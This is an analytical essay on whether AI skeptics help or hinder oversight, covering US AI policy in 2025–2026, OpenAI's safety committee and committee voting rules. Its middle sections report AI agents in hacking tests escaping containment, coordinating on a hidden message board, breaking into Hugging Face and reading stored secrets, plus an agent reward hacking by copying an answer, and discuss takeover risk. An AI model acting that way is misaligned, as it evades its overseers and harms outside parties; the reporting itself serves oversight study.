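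Together, the premises support including skeptics on oversight bodies, but they don't support everything skeptics conclude. Doubters often get a surprising answer when they ask whether a model works outside a test. But some may also predict that models will never get much better, and recent forecasts of that kind have done badly.

### Urgency to build and urgency to restrain

Investors and generals who believe the claim that AI will soon be immensely powerful may want to build it faster, while safety campaigners who believe it may want to stop development. If the claim is hype, both groups are hurrying for no reason, and a doubter who exposes it will slow them both down.

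The historical panels in this section were all deciding whether to build or fund something. By expressing doubts, they saved money on cold fusion, questioned a rush toward the Super, and caused Britain to lose some AI research. Their record is decent evidence for putting doubters on funding committees. It is much weaker evidence for letting doubters relax a precaution, because none of these panels was deciding whether to drop a safeguard.

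Doubt that powerful AI will arrive can justify rejecting a project that depends on it while still supporting a precaution against it. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a project that will return $5 billion if a powerful new kind of AI arrives and nothing if it doesn't. The project is worth funding only if the chance of arrival is above 20%. Suppose the government could also spend $1 billion on a precaution that would prevent a $100 billion disaster, which otherwise has a 20% chance of happening if the AI arrives. The expected loss if the AI arrives is $20 billion, so the precaution is worth buying if the chance of arrival is above 5%. A member who puts the chance at 10% should vote against the project and for the precaution. Some US officials have done the opposite, using skeptics' arguments against new rules while pressing the industry to build faster.

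Fear of a rival can also turn worry about a weapon into a reason to build it, as it did in 1950. Bengio expects the same temptation with China. A government that takes seriously both losing to an adversary and losing control of a machine may still act only on the first, because it is familiar and the second sounds speculative. A useful skeptic would examine claims about the rival as closely as claims about the machine. Oppenheimer's committee tried this in 1949, when it asked whether a Soviet hydrogen bomb would pose any threat that American atomic bombs could not counter.

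## Doubt about AI in the US government, 2025–2026

The officials who set US policy on AI in 2025 and 2026 mostly expected it to be powerful, but they doubted that it would do serious harm and suspected the motives of companies that warned it might. Some changed course after Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was very good at finding ways to break into computers.

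### Vance in Paris and Sacks on X

On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI (Washington Times, 2025).

Vance believed that AI was powerful. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported that he ranked it with the steam engine, and he predicts "countless revolutionary applications" in Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025). When he said that AI would "never replace human beings", he was talking about jobs. He argued against regulation on the grounds that it would favor companies that were already big, and he said that some small firms had blocked European users rather than comply with the EU's privacy law. According to Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*, he was suspicious of any "massive incumbent"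 that asked for safety rules, though he said that safety concerns did not "go out the window".

David Sacks, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, was more of a capability skeptic. On August 9, 2025, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Lichtenberg (2025) sets out his reasons in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. Sacks rejected the idea that one model would reach AGI first, rapidly improve itself and leave every rival behind. He wrote that the best models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. Open-source models offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost, which he said would also stop any one company from controlling AI. He added that AI still needed people to set its objectives, prompt it heavily and check its work. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

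Close competition is good evidence against a single runaway model, but it has little bearing on other dangers. Five companies with equally good models could each release one that helps hackers, and the competition leaves them less time for testing.

Sacks's point about supervision has held up less well, since by the following May a preview of Mythos could usually finish three-hour software tasks. But Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes his caveat that the AI race was moving fast and "this could change".

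### Which policies their views explain

Neither statement can have caused the administration's early decisions, because most of them came first. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and signed a replacement three days later. Vance spoke in Paris almost three weeks later. In June, the US AI Safety Institute, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The administration published its AI Action Plan in July, and Sacks wrote his post in August. Both men may have argued for these steps in private, but their public statements mainly defended a policy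 that Trump had already chosen.

Reporters have linked Sacks more directly to other decisions. Bose reported for Reuters that Sacks presided over a loosening of limits on AI chip shipments to China. Sacks also defended the administration's campaign against state AI laws, which Trump stepped up with an executive order in December 2025. At Davos the next month, Sacks worried that America could "lose the AI race" if states passed 1,200 different laws (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). That argument assumes that AI will be powerful enough to be worth racing for.

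### The response to Mythos

Sacks left his White House job on March 26, 2026. As a special government employee, he could work no more than 130 days in a 12-month period, and he said he had used up his time. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

In a call days later, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft about AI and cyberattacks. A week after the call, Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of firms, as *Axios* (2026) reported. Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks the same week.

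Anthropic said the model had found thousands of severe flaws in software. Some people thought the company was exaggerating to attract customers. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that OpenAI's chief executive compared the company's marketing to building a bomb and then selling shelters. Sacks made a similar complaint on the podcast he co-hosts, but he took the hacking danger more seriously than he had taken Anthropic's earlier warnings.

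Officials could judge Mythos for themselves, because by May the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, mainly on security grounds. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing center early access to their models. The New York Times reported that the administration was considering a formal government review of new models before release, an idea its officials had once mocked.

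Platformer described the new mood as something like "a mild panic". (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models because of a contract dispute with the Pentagon, while others were helping agencies get one of them, Mythos.

### What Trump adopted and what he dropped

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21. He postponed it hours before the ceremony, while some of the invited executives were still on their way, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had spoken with Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg since the previous evening. An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", that Sacks "hated" the order too, and that it was "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that he did not want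 to get in the way of America's lead over China.

On June 2 Trump signed an order that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls nearly identical to the draft. The best-documented change cut the government's early access from 90 days to a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The table separates what the administration adopted from what it only considered.

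| Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Mandatory review of new models before release | Not adopted; the June order disclaims any licensing requirement |
| Up to 90 days of government access before release | In the May draft, then dropped |
| Up to 30 days of access before a company's trusted partners get the model | Adopted on June 2, but voluntary |
| A clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, led by the Treasury | Ordered on June 2, with voluntary help from companies |
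| Suspension of foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Imposed on June 12, after both models were out |
| A safety pact with leading AI companies | Announced in September, but voluntary |

The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks. Axios described the 90 days as time before a model's release, but the 30 days in the signed order end when the company shares the model with its first trusted partners. If those partners get the model two months before the public, the government still gets it about 90 days before the public.

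Trump could have changed course between May 21 and June 2 without coming to think AI more dangerous. Suppose a 90-day review is worth the burden only if the chance of a dangerous model is above 6%. A 30-day review that is a third as burdensome and catches the same problems would be worthwhile above 2%. A president who puts the chance at 4% should therefore reject the 90-day review and sign the 30-day one.

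### The "hoax" and the safety pact

Public alarm grew in September 2026 after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. On September 14, Trump called such warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, while Jensen Huang was on stage at a technology conference, Trump phoned in and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also questioned why chief executives would ask for rules that could cripple their own companies.

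Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

However, the administration did not act as if the whole subject were a hoax. The same month, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. He also announced that he would appoint an AI czar. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, considered this an attempt to repair the industry's image. By November, Trump had also asked his science council, which Sacks co-chaired, for a report on AI's risks.

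He had also begun to call the technology "super intelligence". NIST, the government's standards institute, now uses the term for its AI work in *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last revised on September 30, 2026. The government would probably not have chosen that name if it thought AI was mostly hype.

### Why officials resisted the warnings

Doubt about AI's capabilities explains part of Sacks's position in 2025 but little of what came later. Nobody quoted in the reports on the failed signing denied that Mythos could hack. Opponents objected to regulation, to "doomers" and to losing ground to China.

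The race with China explains more. People who want to win it can be expected to resist precautions that slow companies down and accept ones that burden them little and protect American computers, which is close to what the June order does. The race explains the looser limits on chip sales to China less well. Those sales make more sense as a way to make American AI the world's standard, another aim that Vance described in Paris.

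Commercial interests also played some part, since SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), citing Politico, lists Musk and Zuckerberg among the order's opponents. But the industry was divided, as OpenAI reportedly supported the order and Musk's own xAI had agreed to early testing that same month. Some companies may have wanted testing to stay voluntary. Sacks's finances have also drawn scrutiny. Senator Warren's office pointed out in September 2025 that special government employees work under looser ethics rules and may take private pay. This is a reason to ask about his interests, but not evidence that they determined his advice. His firm had moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House.

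The White House became more worried about AI in the spring, within weeks of Sacks's departure. Mythos appeared at almost the same time, so their effects cannot be separated by timing alone. In May, two months after leaving, Sacks helped stop the order, which suggests that his job had mattered less than it seemed.

Doubters were suspicious of the people giving the warnings throughout the period, from Vance's remark about a "massive incumbent" to Sacks's talk of a "psyop". This suspicion is reasonable up to a point, since a company can gain from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But it can't be refuted if every new warning from a company counts as further evidence of a plot. The hacking evidence may have persuaded officials because the NSA could try the model for itself.

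The officials had a better case than the word "hoax" suggests. Sacks was right that no single model had pulled far ahead of the rest. Mandatory licensing would also give any president power over what AI models may say, and Platformer reports that critics feared this administration would use it to block models it considered "woke" or to extract favors from companies. Voluntary testing avoids that danger and still gives the government some access. But a company can refuse without penalty, and the companies that test least carefully have the most reason to refuse.

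The worry about China is also legitimate, because 90 days is a large part of a lead measured in months. But the delays would not accumulate from one model to the next. If every American model came out 90 days late, the country's public models would stay 90 days behind where they would otherwise have been. Companies could keep doing research in the meantime, and the government could do some of its testing while companies were preparing for release anyway.

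### Hacking and loss of control

Mythos seems to have changed officials' beliefs about cyberattacks but done little to change their beliefs about losing control of AI. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that more powerful models had "spooked some federal officials" and gives Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws as the main example.

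The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, supports the same conclusion. Its only capability threshold is for hacking. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a biological virus, or that resisted being switched off, would not qualify on those grounds. The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it has no provision for a model that does so without instructions.

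The administration responded to the September reports about loss of control with the safety pact. Officials built their own tests for hacking but left loss of control largely to the companies. By November, they had not explained how they would check whether the companies kept their promises.

At first, an official could reasonably treat the two dangers differently. Mythos showed that a model could find ways into other computers when people asked it to. An AI that escaped its makers would need that ability, so Mythos should have raised everyone's estimate of what such an AI could do. But the ability to hack on request is weak evidence about whether a model would ever act against its makers' wishes. The September reports directly addressed that question, and a president who wanted to dismiss them needed to explain what was wrong with them.

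### The independence of the testing center

Officials who don't trust AI companies to describe their own models need someone else to test those models. In the US government, the Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is responsible for much of that work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The whole budget would pay for about five trials like Active Site's study of novices in the laboratory.

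The center has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST, the center's parent institute, is now acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

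On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around the time Mythos appeared, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources.

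A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This argument is serious, since the American uranium project sped up once Vannevar Bush took its case to Roosevelt. Supporters of the change think the center could gain prominence and funding.

Critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. The testers' new supervisors also help carry out a policy of keeping America ahead in AI, much as the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors it regulated. Before Mythos appeared, Kratsios complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He may judge test results fairly, but he would be deciding what to do with evidence against a view he expressed in public.

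Neither report contains evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But as long as the center keeps its reports private, outsiders are unlikely to notice if someone does.

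## Safety committees at AI companies

Government testers see a new model only when its maker agrees to share it. A committee inside the company can examine the model earlier and may have the power to block its release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power and had it in July 2026, when the company's models broke into another firm's computers. The committee's chair clearly does not doubt that AI is powerful, so the committee's troubles probably have other causes.

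### What the committee can stop

OpenAI's board created a safety committee in May 2024 to make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members. According to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, the board made the committee independent that September and let it delay launches. Altman left the committee the same month.

The committee's legal position dates from October 2025, when OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change in return for promises.

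Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require precautions, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. In these decisions, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' profits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls the committee "a critical decision maker". On paper, the committee has more power than the US government has under President Trump's June order, which provides for early access to models but no right to refuse their release.

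Outsiders will find it hard to tell how far the approval right goes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who criticized the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the right or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. So outsiders don't know whether OpenAI can release a model if the committee does nothing.

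The memorandum explicitly provides only for halting a release, though a model can do damage long before anyone proposes to release it. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, and a demand for precautions could presumably include stopping a test.

### What the members have said

In November 2025 the committee had four members. The chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When he joined the board, OpenAI described his research as mostly about AI safety and robustness. The others were Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer who used to work for Sony.

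O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, quotes Kolter as saying that very few people had anticipated "the explosion of capabilities, the explosion of risks that are emerging right now", so he cannot be called a capability skeptic. He does not sound like a risk skeptic either, though he gave no probability of a catastrophe.

Kolter gave examples of what worried him. An agent (an AI that carries out tasks by itself) might read malicious text on the internet and accidentally leak data. Models might help users with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and chatbots might harm people's mental health. He also mentioned the security of model weights. He did not mention a model attacking another company without being asked to. Kolter was talking to a reporter and may well have had other dangers in mind, so his examples only hint at what the committee was watching for.

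The other three members' jobs are poor evidence of what they think about AI, so calling any of them a skeptic would be a guess. A general who ran cyber operations might worry about hacking and think losing control of AI is far-fetched, or he might worry about both. D'Angelo voted to remove Altman as chief executive in 2023, so he is evidently willing to confront management, but the board's stated reason was that Altman had not been candid with it.

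### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later, he had to answer in court, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. *Not For Private Gain* quotes his testimony of May 12, 2026, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

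This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management proposes, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the members think AI is. A member who merely distrusts a company's test results will ask the same questions as one who fears a catastrophe. Frances Kelsey, for example, delayed thalidomide's approval by asking for better studies, without predicting what the drug would do.

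The effect of the delays is also hard to judge, because Kolter's description would fit both a three-day wait for a table of results and three months of work on a new safeguard. Management may have not pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for things that management was ready to give.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents in the tests were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, such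 as passwords. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the tests.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI needed a week to realize that they were its own, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Not For Private Gain notes that the monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for two months. In May, a team noticed agents leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board, and saw some of them reach the internet without permission. On Saturday, June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff judged that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed a server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the hacking tests three days later.

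OpenAI has since acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The decision of June 27 was harder than it now looks, because security tools raise many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and no outsider had yet been hurt. But pausing one evaluation for a few days would have caused little disruption. The episode resembles the months before Three Mile Island, when engineers in different offices knew about stuck valves and nobody acted on all the reports together. People stop treating a fault as a warning once it becomes familiar, and one OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

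It isn't clear that doubt was a factor. The on-call staff may have thought the agents couldn't do serious harm, which would be capability skepticism. They may instead have believed that the network would contain the agents, or followed instructions that didn't call for a stop.

The committee's role before July is unknown. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. This is its only documented role, and it began after the damage was done. In September, TechCrunch asked OpenAI what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents and got no reply (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*).

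The memorandum shows how the committee could have missed the warnings even if everyone followed the rules. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings, and he receives whatever the board receives about safety. He would learn of an on-call engineer's decision on a Saturday that way only if managers had thought it worth telling the board.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI delayed both training and a model release after the break-in. In August it said it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for good results, and was holding back its largest planned run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its new model, Astra, which it thought might have reached the highest of its written thresholds for hacking ability. The large run resumed on August 28, and Astra came out in the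 first week of September.

TechCrunch reported that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's. If so, it presumably approved the release of OpenAI's most capable model at hacking about six weeks after the company disclosed the break-in. That may have been sensible, because OpenAI had tightened its security in the meantime and a model's behavior in a loosely guarded test is a poor guide to its behavior behind a product's safeguards. Because the committee's work is confidential, outsiders can't tell what conditions it set, if any.

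The second pause went further than the first, with OpenAI stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed on October 1, and frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

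In June, OpenAI's staff had let tests continue although agents had already reached the internet. In September, the company stopped work on all its strongest models for 11 days after a similar event, probably because everyone had by then seen what could follow when agents got online. State attorneys general were also investigating the break-in, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had alarmed the public. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, adds that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan. A company with such a shortage loses less by pausing training, because it can use some of the machines to serve customers.

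### A member who fears a takeover

Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on September 9, eleven days before the second pause began. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, and he led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

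In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk substantially if it did what the situation required.

Christiano's argument starts from the prospect that AI will soon do all AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, and he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Better models would then do better research, which would produce still better models. He thinks they might make more progress in methods within six months than people have made in nearly a decade. Companies also train agents to get as much reward as they can, and an agent that pursues reward may get more of it by deceiving people or taking control away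 from them.

OpenAI's own investigation gives the last step some support. In one case, which fell far short of seizing power, an agent assigned to recreate a program exploited a security flaw to find the original and copied the answer. It received a reward for succeeding, so the training encouraged it to do the same again.

Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said the figures only expressed how big he thought the problem was. They imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expected the danger to grow.

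The appointment also helped OpenAI meet a legal deadline. Delaware had required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the nonprofit's directors not sit on the company's board. Until then, only Kolter had met this condition. Christiano became the second about seven weeks before the deadline, since he attends the company's board meetings only as a nonvoting observer. OpenAI could have satisfied Delaware by appointing someone much less worried about AI, so choosing him suggests some willingness to hear bad news.

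It had a drawback for the government, however. Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Commerce Department's testing center, where he agreed to stay out of all model evaluations and everything that concerns OpenAI. The center is short of money and leaders, and it now tests models without one of the country's best-known safety researchers.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year closer to 10% than to 1%. He might have said the same in September, when his estimate was 4%, because 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio. But he sounded more worried in November, and he named evidence that had changed his view, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Moving from 4% to 10% takes evidence that is about 2.7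 times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it is not, which is a modest requirement given that month's results.

He also called for AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms "right now", because he thinks their security is so poor that others could steal their methods. In his view, if the companies kept making improvements and later slowed down for safety, a thief could use those improvements to race ahead. He said fixing the security would take months, possibly as long as a year. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view.

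### What one worried member can change

The timing of the September pause is not enough to credit Christiano with it. OpenAI had already paused some training in August, and by September 11, two days after his appointment, Siddiqui was reporting that Altman had discussed a joint pause with rival companies at a recent staff meeting. The immediate cause of the September pause was a model that reached the internet. Crediting Christiano would require evidence that he or the committee asked for the pause. By mid-November he had evidently not persuaded the companies to take the measure he considers most urgent, because he still needed to tell them to stop.

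One member's higher estimate of the risk may not change the outcome of many votes. Suppose one member of a committee puts the risk of a takeover at 10% and the other four put it at 1%. If a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk, and its downsides are a ten-thousandth as bad as a takeover, it is worth taking when the risk is above 0.1%, so all five should vote for it. If the downsides are 50 times as bad, the threshold is 5%, and the worried member loses by four votes to one. Unless the others change their minds, both results are the same as they would have been without that member.

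Other committee members might defer to Christiano because he knows more about alignment than almost anyone. A committee can rely too much on such an expert, as in Lam's account of board members who supported the first strong opinion they heard. Kolter's own expertise makes this less likely at OpenAI than on a committee of generals and lawyers.

A worried member can do the most good by changing what the committee asks about. Someone who expects agents to escape their tests will want to hear about every escape, including harmless ones. Learning whether an alert like the one on June 27 now reaches the committee within a day or two would therefore be more informative than counting how often the committee delays a model. The committee made the two formal requests that Kolter described in the roughly 20 months after it gained the power to delay launches, a little over one a year. If it makes two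 or three next year, the reason could be Christiano, more dangerous models or chance.

### Why oversight was weak

Doubt seems to be a minor cause of the committee's weakness. Even if all its members had shared Christiano's fears in June, they could not have stopped the evaluation without knowing about the alert. A committee of skeptics that did know about it would have had good reason to act without forecasting anything, because the agents had already left the place where they were supposed to stay.

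The members also have little time to review records such as security logs themselves. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs a company, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff.

The lack of staff would be easy to fix. Under the memorandum, the company must lend the nonprofit the people it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how many, the nonprofit's board decides, so management can't refuse. But before Christiano joined, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, so mostly the same people would have been on both sides of a dispute. By the campaign's count, six of the ten had business ties to OpenAI or its market. Quora, for example, is a large OpenAI customer.

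The directors may also not see oversight as the nonprofit's job. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so his answer is limited evidence of how he sees its role. Still, a board that sees itself as a grantmaker will hire grant staff before it hires people to question engineers, and by September the nonprofit had announced several hires for its grant programs.

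Without staff, the committee learns about trouble from managers or from employees willing to go around them. Employees may have become less willing to do so after OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees in October. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other bodies, that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the break-in. They deny leaking anything to the press and say they dealt with outside safety groups as their jobs required. This is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the firings. Even so, employees who aren't sure why the three were fired could reasonably decide to keep quiet. The outside assessors OpenAI has since agreed to admit could make up for some of that silence.

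Beliefs about AI still matter, because busy people ask first about the dangers they have thought of. If Kolter's examples from 2025 are representative, the committee was thinking mainly about users and thieves. A member with Christiano's fears might have asked months earlier whether any agent had ever escaped. In that case, the team that saw an escape in May would have had someone to tell.

### Anthropic's trust and LeCun at Meta

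Anthropic instead has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023. Its small group of trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. They do not vote on releases, so a trustee's opinion of AI affects a model only through the directors the trust picks and the advice it gives. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024 to work for the government.

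Anthropic's leaders talk about catastrophic risk more than the leaders of any other large AI company. Yet Axios reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models also hacked real systems during tests. The campaigners consider OpenAI's case the most serious because they attribute the other two to an outside contractor's mistakes in setting up the tests. Three companies are too few to prove much, but they talk about danger very differently and all failed to keep a hacking test sealed, so taking a risk seriously evidently does not ensure that the network settings are checked.

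The best-known doubter at Meta was Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025. He has argued since early 2023 that large language models are an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI. During that time Meta published the weights of its Llama language models for anyone to download, and LeCun publicly defended the practice. Publishing weights is irreversible, so underestimating a model's capabilities would do the most lasting harm in decisions to release them.

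There is little sign, however, that LeCun's doubt decided the matter. He was a scientist and an advocate, but Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company, had the last word. In a public letter of July 2024, Zuckerberg gave largely commercial reasons for openness: Meta did not want to depend on a rival's closed system, and unlike its competitors, its business did not rely on selling access to models. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened as AI approached superintelligence. LeCun was still chief scientist then, and still thought that language models would never reach that level.

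## Committee rules that make doubt useful

Yann LeCun's doubts about language models probably changed little at Meta, because someone else decided what to release. A doubter with a vote on an oversight body has more influence. Whether that influence does harm depends partly on how the body counts votes and how it gathers evidence beforehand.

### How many votes should stop a release

Suppose five people review each new model, and each either flags it as dangerous or lets it through. Each member flags a dangerous model 70% of the time and a safe one 20% of the time. They judge independently, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under majority rule, three flags stop the model. The chance that at least three members flag a dangerous one is

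10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick the three or four members who flag it. The committee catches 84% of dangerous models, which is better than any member would do alone. Putting 0.2 in place of 0.7, and 0.8 in place of 0.3, gives the share of safe models it stops by mistake, 5.8%.

Now replace one member with a capability skeptic, who flags only 30% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones.

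| Committee | Flags needed | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five similar members | 3 | 84% | 5.8% |
| Four of them and a doubter | 3 | 73% | 3.5% |
| Five similar members | 2 | 97% | 26% |
| Four of them and a doubter | 2 | 94% | 20% |

The doubter does much more damage under majority rule than when two flags are enough to block a model. Under majority rule, the doubter lets through about 11 more of every 100 dangerous models and saves only 2 more of every 100 safe ones from being blocked. When two flags are enough, the doubter lets through 3 more dangerous models and saves 6 more safe ones.

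On a committee that includes the doubter, lowering the requirement from three flags to two catches 21 more of every 100 dangerous models but also stops 17 more of every 100 safe ones. If one model in 20 is dangerous, the change is worth making when a missed danger does more than about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. This is easily the case if a false alarm means a two-week delay and a missed danger means an epidemic, but it might not be if a false alarm means permanently banning a useful medical model.

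A flag from the doubter also deserves more attention than a flag from anyone else. It is six times as likely when the model is dangerous as when it is safe (30% against 5%), whereas another member's flag is only 3.5 times as likely. The doubter's silence is much weaker evidence, because the doubter is usually silent about dangerous models too. A vote count ignores this difference, so when the doubter flags a model, the chair should stop and ask why.

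### When members make the same mistakes

Members of a real committee are less independent than this assumes, because they often read the same briefing from the same managers. Suppose that half the time all five original members follow the company's test report, which is right as often as a single member, and the other half they judge for themselves. Majority rule then catches 77% of dangerous models instead of 84%, and false alarms more than double, to 13%. If they always follow the report, the committee does no better than a single member under any voting rule, catching 70% of dangerous models with a 20% false alarm rate.

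Suppose instead that four members follow the report and the fifth has a separate source of information. If the rule requires two, three or four flags, the four decide the outcome however the fifth votes. The fifth member can help only by showing the others what the report left out.

That is the main argument for discussion before a vote. If one member has learned that agents escaped from a test, that fact should count for far more than one flag in five. But discussion also spreads mistakes, as it did on Lam's boards, where the first strong opinion tended to win. Members can avoid some of this by writing down their estimates and reasons before the meeting, then discussing them, then voting. The written estimates also make it easier to see later who changed their mind, and on what evidence.

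### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

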